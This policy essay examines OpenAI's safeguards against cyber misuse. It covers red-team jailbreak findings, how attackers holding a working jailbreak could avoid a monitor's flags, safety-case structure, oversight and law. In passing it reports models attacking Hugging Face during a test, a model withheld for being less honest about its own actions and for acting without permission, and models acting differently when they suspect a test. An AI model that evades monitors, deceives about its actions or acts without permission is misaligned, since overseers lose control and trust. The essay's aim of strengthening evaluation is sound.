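At an illustrative $300 an hour, the 229 hours that OpenAI's red-teamers averaged per jailbreak would cost roughly $69,000, and UK AISI's ten hours would cost $3,000. Neither price would stop a group planning the kind of campaign OpenAI worries about. The claim that jailbreaks are hard to find is also difficult to disprove, because the system card gives no minimum number of hours that would count as hard. A developer could set a minimum before testing, such as 500 hours for an expert team, and commit to adding safeguards or delaying the release if the team found a jailbreak sooner.

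The case for detection and enforcement is weaker against attackers who already have a jailbreak that evades the monitor. On hard test cases the monitor caught 77.8% of dangerous prompts, so an attacker who tries many prompts will probably raise some flags before she succeeds. But OpenAI's red-teamers were looking for ways past the monitor itself, and anyone who has one of their jailbreaks can avoid the flags that usually start an account review. Late detection can still work, as it did against GTG-1002, but by then the operators had broken into several organizations.

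Repairs help only with jailbreaks the company knows about, and fixing one may leave others like it, as UK AISI's repeated breaks of GPT-5.6 suggest. OpenAI's response to other kinds of outside report is disputed. In DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation, independent researchers say they found flaws that exposed staff messages and that the company initially disregarded their reports. A spokesman says it acted immediately. The flaws were in OpenAI's own systems, so its response to them is only indirect evidence of how it handles jailbreaks.

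OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient in September. By then it had better evidence that jailbreaks were hard to find, because four private organizations had failed to find a severe one. But its published tests still didn't seem to cover account enforcement.

### Which of the remaining risks can anyone measure?

The GPT-5.3-Codex system card lists six further areas of risk that remained at release. A developer could measure some of them directly and others only roughly.

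| Remaining risk | A possible measurement | Figure in the system card |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms delay the discovery of real attackers | Label a random sample of flagged sessions, and time how long reviewers take to reach the dangerous ones | Precision on deliberately hard cases |
| Bad actors gain trusted access | Have testers apply with false papers and cover stories | None |
| Attackers split a campaign into low-risk steps | Have testers run split campaigns, and count how many the company notices | None |
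| Identity checks fail, or banned users return | Try false identities, and look for links between new and banned accounts | None |
| Experts disagree about how to label a case | Have several experts label the same cases separately | None |
| Unknown universal jailbreaks remain | Compare what independent teams find | Six complete ones from OpenAI's campaign and one from UK AISI |

False alarms and disputed labels are the easiest to measure, because the company already has the cases and the experts. OpenAI's red-teamers reported 279 missed cases, and its labellers didn't confirm 147 of them. Those 147 are an unknown mixture of mistakes and honest disagreements. Separating the two would show how blurred the policy's boundary is, which affects every other score. If experts disagree about one borderline case in ten, a monitor that scores 95% on such cases may only be reproducing the opinions of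 whoever labelled them.

Tests of trusted access provide weaker evidence. If none of 100 false applicants got through, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. Testers may also be worse at lying than a practiced intelligence service. The company can count the banned users it recognizes when they return, but those who evade detection look like new customers.

Unknown jailbreaks sound impossible to count, but a method that ecologists use for animals gives a rough estimate. Suppose one team finds ten universal jailbreaks, another finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's jailbreaks, so its eight finds may be about 40% of the total:

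(10 × 8) / 4 = 20

Together the teams have found 14 jailbreaks, which leaves about six unfound. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones and miss the difficult ones. It is also hard to tell when two similar prompts count as the same jailbreak. But the overlap between the lists is still useful, and a developer that reports only the total leaves it out.

### What a safety case adds

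A safety case is a more demanding way to justify a decision like this. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Anthropic adopts UK AISI's definition, which also requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety cases come from safety-critical industries and that the debate about how to apply them to frontier AI is still young.

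*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A system card can report that red-teamers found six jailbreaks in 1,375 hours and leave readers to decide what that implies about the model's safety. In a safety case, the developer has to state the conclusion and the reasoning that leads to it, so critics can challenge each step.

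*Safety Cases* (2024) gives a procedure for building a safety case. The developer specifies the outcomes it must prevent, argues that the parts of the system won't cause them, and then looks for harm that could arise from the way the parts interact. That last step matters for a safety stack because layers can fail together. The developer draws the argument as a flow chart of claims and the reasoning that connects them, and can give each claim a probability and combine these into an overall estimate of risk.

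UK AISI's guidance on misuse safeguards follows a similar order. A developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence, plans how to reassess them after release, and then justifies the conclusion that all this is enough. Stating the requirement first stops the developer from choosing a standard that its results happen to meet.

Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably infeasible. It thinks a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, and that a full one could be hundreds of pages long.

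OpenAI has started to use safety cases for decisions about training rather than release. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new AI abilities add complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

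The guidelines are meant to keep a company from persuading itself that its case is sound. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that a second person writes a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the case and estimates the risk independently, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. If a problem that undermines the case is found later, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start a plan for pausing all affected runs.

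OpenAI could easily apply the same rules to a release. A dissenter who read the argument for GPT-5.3-Codex might have asked how the monitor would detect people using a jailbreak that had just defeated it.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the full list of guidelines would be far better than current practice but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of thezvi's worries is "the enumeration pattern", in which a list of remaining risks contains only those its writers thought of. OpenAI has had this problem. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a new long-running model saw failures that existing pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from those failures. It regards the experience as support for releasing models gradually, but the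 experience also shows that a well-supported case can miss a hazard.

### A safety case for a cyber stack, in outline

The main claim might be: "For the next six months, releasing this model to these users with these safeguards adds no more than a stated risk of severe cyber harm." Each part of that claim limits the scope of the argument. If the company opens the model to automated use through its API, or stops keeping some customers' records, it needs to revise the argument. Because the claim is about added risk, the company also has to compare the model with others attackers could use, as Anthropic did when defending Fable 5.

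| Supporting claim | Evidence that would support it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The threat model covers the likely routes to severe harm | Past incidents, threat intelligence, a dissent report | Nobody can list what nobody has thought of |
| Ordinary users can't get enough help for a serious campaign | Attacks on the whole stack during long tasks, by testers as skilled as the expected attackers | A longer search might succeed |
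| The company stops those who do get help before they cause severe harm | Exercises in which testers run campaigns from ordinary accounts | OpenAI has published no such exercise |
| Trusted users can't turn their access into a serious attack | False applications, simulated account theft, attempts to attack unapproved targets | Legitimate and malicious work look alike |
| The model won't cause severe harm by acting without permission | Decoy tests, monitoring of real use, isolation tests | The model may behave differently when it suspects a test |
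| The company will notice if the case stops being true | Repair times confirmed by outsiders, and written conditions for withdrawing the model | Secret jailbreaks produce no report |

The claim about stopping attackers in time is the weakest link, and a rough calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose that 20 capable groups try to misuse the model in a year. Each has a 50% chance of finding a lasting jailbreak, and a group that has one and escapes detection has a 1% chance of causing severe harm. If *d* is the chance that the company stops such a group in time, the yearly risk of severe harm is about

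20 × 0.5 × (1 − *d*) × 0.01 = 0.1 × (1 − *d*)

| Chance of stopping a group in time | Approximate yearly risk |
|---:|---:|
| 90% | 1% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 9% |

All these numbers are invented, and 1% a year would already be alarming for harm on the scale OpenAI defines. But a reader couldn't determine from the published evidence which row applies. Halving the chance that a group finds a jailbreak would only halve the risk, whereas the estimated risk varies ninefold depending on the assumption about detection.

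A blind exercise would narrow that uncertainty. The company could hire a skilled team to buy ordinary accounts and pursue a forbidden goal against practice targets for a month, without warning the staff who review accounts. It could then report how far the team got before each ban and how often it came back. One team's results wouldn't settle the matter, since a real group might be more patient. But the exercise would test the whole stack, whereas measuring a monitor's recall on single exchanges tests only part of it.

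### Who decides whether the evidence is enough?

OpenAI is the first to judge whether its own safeguards are sufficient. Its internal Safety Advisory Group found the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex sufficient after receiving a private Safeguards Report, which the system card summarizes publicly. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. It said that it "may" review these decisions with the advisory group and that the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" oversee them, so it is unclear which decisions get this extra scrutiny.

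A company that decides whether its own safeguards are good enough also interprets the rules for that decision. In a February system card, OpenAI noted that its Preparedness Framework could be read as requiring safeguards for any internal use of a High cyber model. It said it had meant to require them only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI admitted in the same card that it had no robust tests for that kind of autonomy, and that its monitoring of internal use wouldn't be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal risks. Five months later, its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Because the test wasn't ordinary staff work, the stricter reading might not have prevented the attack, but OpenAI's narrower reading loosened a requirement that it wasn't ready to meet.

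Commercial pressure may also affect the decision. Two employees told the Times they had warned executives about poor monitoring during tests, months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. They said the executives replied that the tests had to run as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. David Robinson, who helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 launches, resigned and wrote that the company was failing to take the care he thought necessary. The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* reports his criticism and OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

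Days before Robinson's article appeared, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model was less honest about its own actions than its predecessor and more likely to act without permission. This shows that the company's process can stop a release. However, the cancellation is a less demanding test of the misuse safeguards, because a model that deceives its users is also a poor product. According to thezvi, Altman described the cancellation as part of the "normal course" of business.

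Outside testers can influence a release but can't forbid it. UK AISI broke the safeguards of three successive OpenAI models. OpenAI fixed what it could and released all three. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's own researchers, including unreleased models and monitoring systems. But their first assessments cover safeguards during training and internal use, so they won't show whether the cyber stack stops malicious customers.

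Governments have stronger powers but have used them unevenly. The US government forced Fable 5 off the market over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before UK AISI could confirm its repairs. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties approve its guardrails, though thezvi reports doubts about the case's legal merit. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. Common standards would make it harder for one company to quietly relax its requirements, but the companies would still be setting their own standards.

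### What the law requires

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company follows California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU AI Act. Both laws are mainly about assessing and reporting risks. Neither sets a minimum recall for monitors or a maximum number of jailbreaks, and neither requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model.

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, including with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its signatories must always assess four risks, one of which is cyber offence. They must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies why the remaining risk is acceptable and says when that justification would no longer hold. This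 comes close to requiring a safety case, but the developer still decides what risk is acceptable.

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, is much lower than OpenAI's. But its definition covers cyberattacks in which the model acts without meaningful human oversight. People directed the GTG-1002 attacks, so even a far more destructive version of that campaign might fall outside the definition. California's rules may therefore apply more clearly to a model that attacks on its own than to human misuse, which most of the stack is meant to prevent.

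OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements, so it could legally drop them. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on what a model can do, and promises support for state laws until Congress acts. OpenAI has a commercial interest in rules that also bind its competitors, but that doesn't make the proposal bad. A rule for cyber safeguards would be most useful if it required companies to test the claims they currently leave unmeasured, such as how often they stop an attacker who has a working jailbreak.

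### Can outsiders check the case without helping attackers?

OpenAI wrote the argument for releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, gathered most of the evidence and judged the result. It keeps the full Safeguards Report private, so a reader of the system card can find weak points in the summary but can't tell whether the full report addresses them. The company also earns money from each release. Even a careful and honest safety team could trust its own tests too much, especially when a launch date is close.

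OpenAI replies that the private report includes information that would help attackers. This is a good reason to withhold details they could plan around, such as which disguises the monitor tends to miss or how many flags lead to a ban. But it's a poor reason to withhold the structure of the argument, which would tell attackers little about how to avoid detection. For example, OpenAI could publish the claim "we expect to stop most users of a secret jailbreak within a stated time", along with the type of test behind it, so that critics could see whether the company had tested the claim.

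Reviewers can privately examine safeguard details that shouldn't be made public. OpenAI has shown UK AISI's testers confidential details of its safeguards, and a company could show a reviewer its whole Safeguards Report under a similar arrangement. California's law also lets companies redact published documents to protect security if they explain the type of redaction and keep the original.

An outside group has also published its judgement of OpenAI's evidence before. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research examined OpenAI's analysis of a training mistake and mostly agreed with it. A similar review of a cyber stack would need more confidential material, so the terms of access would matter more.

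thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's explanation of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learned in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. These terms protect Apollo's right to reach unfavourable conclusions, though readers may not see all the evidence for them. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

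How freely staff can talk to these reviewers is also in dispute. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals have left colleagues unsure what they may discuss with outside experts. OpenAI says, in a response reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the three broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. Outsiders can't settle that disagreement from the published statements. An outside review of a safety case will work much better if the company states in writing what employees may show the reviewers, because the people who ran the tests often know best where the argument is weak.
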